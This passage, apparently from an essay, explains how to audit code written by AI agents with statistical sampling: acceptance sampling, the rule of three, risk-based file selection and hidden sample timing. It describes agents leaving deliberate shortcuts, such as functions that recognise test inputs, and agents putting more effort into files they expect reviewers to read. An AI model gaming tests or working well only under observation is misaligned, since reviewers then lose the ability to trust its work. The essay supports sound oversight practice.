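Suppose the reviewer reads all 100 files and finds nothing wrong. Manufacturers have long had to interpret similar results. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the American standards institute NIST, describes how the US military tested bullets in the Second World War. Testing used up the bullets, so inspectors couldn't test them all, but untested bullets could have failed in battle. They therefore tested a random sample and accepted or rejected the whole batch based on the results. NIST stresses that this method is for deciding whether a batch is acceptable, not for estimating its quality.

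If the reviewer finds no bad files in the sample, the project contains at most about 28 at 95% confidence, assuming the reviewer recognises every bad file they read. With 28 bad files, a random sample would miss them all about 5% of the time, and with more it would do so less often. If s is 0.6, the limit rises to about 48, and the reviewer would typically have read two of these without recognising them. If s is 0.4, the limit is about 73.

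A project with no bad files also produces a clean sample, so none of these limits is a best guess. The chance that the project has fewer than 28 bad files also depends on how likely bad files were before the sample was checked, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of ways to show that cattle are free of a disease. Suppose a team believes that an agent left shortcuts in either 20 files or none, with equal probability. With s at 0.6, a clean sample lowers the chance of shortcuts from 50% to about 22%. If the team had started at 10%, because the agent had a good record, the chance would fall to about 3%.

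The team should also decide beforehand what it will do if the reviewer finds something. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a plan by how many items to inspect and how many defective ones to tolerate before rejecting the batch. Tolerating one bad file in the sample would raise the limit for a perfect reviewer from about 28 to about 45. Some tolerance is reasonable for ordinary bugs, since few large projects have none, but zero is better for deliberate shortcuts because even one casts doubt on the agent's other work.

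A rejected project may still be salvageable, because finding one fault can help reviewers find others, as it did when Yao and colleagues reused TestJack's tests. A reviewer who finds a function that recognises a test's input can have a script search the other 900 files for the tests' inputs. If the project contains twenty similar shortcuts, finding one may lead the reviewer to most of the others within minutes.

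### The rule of three and random tests

If something has not gone wrong in n random trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, again at 95% confidence. This shortcut works because the chance of n clean trials at a failure rate p is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 5%.

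For the 100 files, the rule gives a limit of 3%, or 30 bad files in the project. This is slightly higher than 28 because the rule doesn't account for the reviewer having read a tenth of the project. For an imperfect reviewer, the limit is 3/(n × s), which is 5%, or 50 files, if s is 0.6.

The rule gives a tighter limit for automatic tests, because a computer can run so many. In Regehr's final check of Claude's C Compiler, about 200,000 random programs from each of two tools produced no miscompilations. For each tool, that puts the failure rate below about 1 in 67,000. Reaching the same limit by reading files would require sampling at least 67,000 of them.

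Suppose a team tests a billing function on 30,000 random changes of plan and compares each charge with a written rule. If every charge is right, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. For a company with a million plan changes a year, that still allows up to 100 wrong bills a year. This limit also applies only to inputs like those the test program generates. If the program picks only dates in 2026, it never tries 29 February, so the function could get every leap day wrong and another million tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

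The rule also offers little protection against attackers, who don't choose inputs at random. If one command in a billion gets past a permission check, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds it can use it every time.

Two mistakes in counting tests can make the limit look better than it is. The first is counting tests run before the latest change to the code, which may have introduced a new fault. The second is counting tests that can't detect a failure. For example, a tool that detects only crashes could run the billing function a million times without checking whether the prices are correct.

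### Choosing files by risk

So far the reviewer has treated all files alike, but some can do far more harm than others. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes. Companies such as Meta already select changes by risk automatically.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 files handle money or permissions. The team could spend its 25 hours in at least three ways: reading 100 random files, having two people each read all 50 sensitive files, or having one person read the sensitive files and 50 random files from the other 950. These are the chances of finding at least one bad file if s is 0.6 and the two readers make unrelated mistakes:

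| Where the bad files are | 100 random files | 50 sensitive files, read twice | 50 sensitive files and 50 random others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 among the sensitive files | 6% | 84% | 60% |
| 10 among the others | 46% | 0% | 27% |
| 20 among the others | 71% | 0% | 47% |

The mixed plan is usually the best choice. It makes the reviewer ten times as likely to catch a single fault in the most dangerous code, and still has a fair chance of revealing widespread shortcuts elsewhere. But the reviewer learns less about the other 950 files. Even if the 50 chosen at random are clean, up to about 93 of the 950 could still be bad.

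Without a random share, the team wouldn't learn whether it had judged risk correctly. The placeholder that made Bun crash on some large projects was in code for storing file names, which few people would rank among the riskiest. An agent might also learn that people read only the payment code, and take shortcuts in other code instead. And because the sensitive files aren't typical, the share of bad files among them is a poor estimate of the share in the rest of the project.

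*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends a similar mixture of random and targeted audits. It proposes that auditors question AI researchers about work that agents largely did, to check that someone understands it. If a quarter of the contributions would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits, so the paper recommends looking for warning signs when failures are rare. It still recommends choosing some audits at random, so that the organisation can track changes over time.

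A convenient sample can provide much less information than a random one of the same size. A reviewer might choose ten folders at random and read ten files in each, because neighbouring files are easier to understand together. But one agent may have written a whole folder and made the same choices throughout it. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction for sampling animals from the same herd, which also resemble each other. The correction divides the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number taken from each group and ρ measures how similar the members are, from 0 to 1. With ten files per folder and a ρ of 0.2, the 100 files provide about as much information as 36 files chosen individually at random.

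### When to draw the sample

The reviewer should choose the files only after the agents have finished. If the agents know beforehand which 100 files someone will read, they can do those properly and neglect the other 900, which gives the sample the same weakness as visible tests. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because agents may put more effort into files they expect a reviewer to read.

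Comprehension audits would apply the same principle to people. The auditors would prepare without telling the researchers responsible, then hold the meeting before anyone had time to catch up on work they hadn't understood.

The team can save a fixed copy of the finished project and pick the files from it with a program that the agents can't access. If the agents later change the code, the result applies only to the saved copy. If the agents fix the faults that the reviewer found, the team needs to draw a new sample, because the agents now know which 100 files were in the old one.

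### Faults that no single file contains

The calculation assumes that a reviewer can recognise a bad file by reading it. That isn't true of SpecBench's SQL database, where the code for joining tables and the code for grouping them each looked normal. For a fault like that, s may be close to zero for each file, so reading more files one by one would hardly help.

Reading both files together might expose the fault, but the chance that both are among the 100 randomly sampled files is about 1%. If the fault spans three files, the chance that all three are sampled is about 0.1%. Even if all the relevant files are sampled, the reviewer might read them on different days and not connect them.

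Spot-checking can also miss omissions, because a reviewer can't pick a file that an agent never wrote. Omissions caused most of the faulty fixes that Guo and colleagues studied. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the list of requirements and look for the code that meets each one.

The reviewer could therefore spend some of the 25 hours on tasks instead of files. One task might be removing an employee's access to a document when they leave the company. The reviewer would read every file involved, from the personnel record to the permission check, then run the task and see whether the former employee can still open the document. Five hours is enough to read 20 files this way. Choosing some tasks at random from the specification would keep the agents from predicting which ones the reviewer will check.
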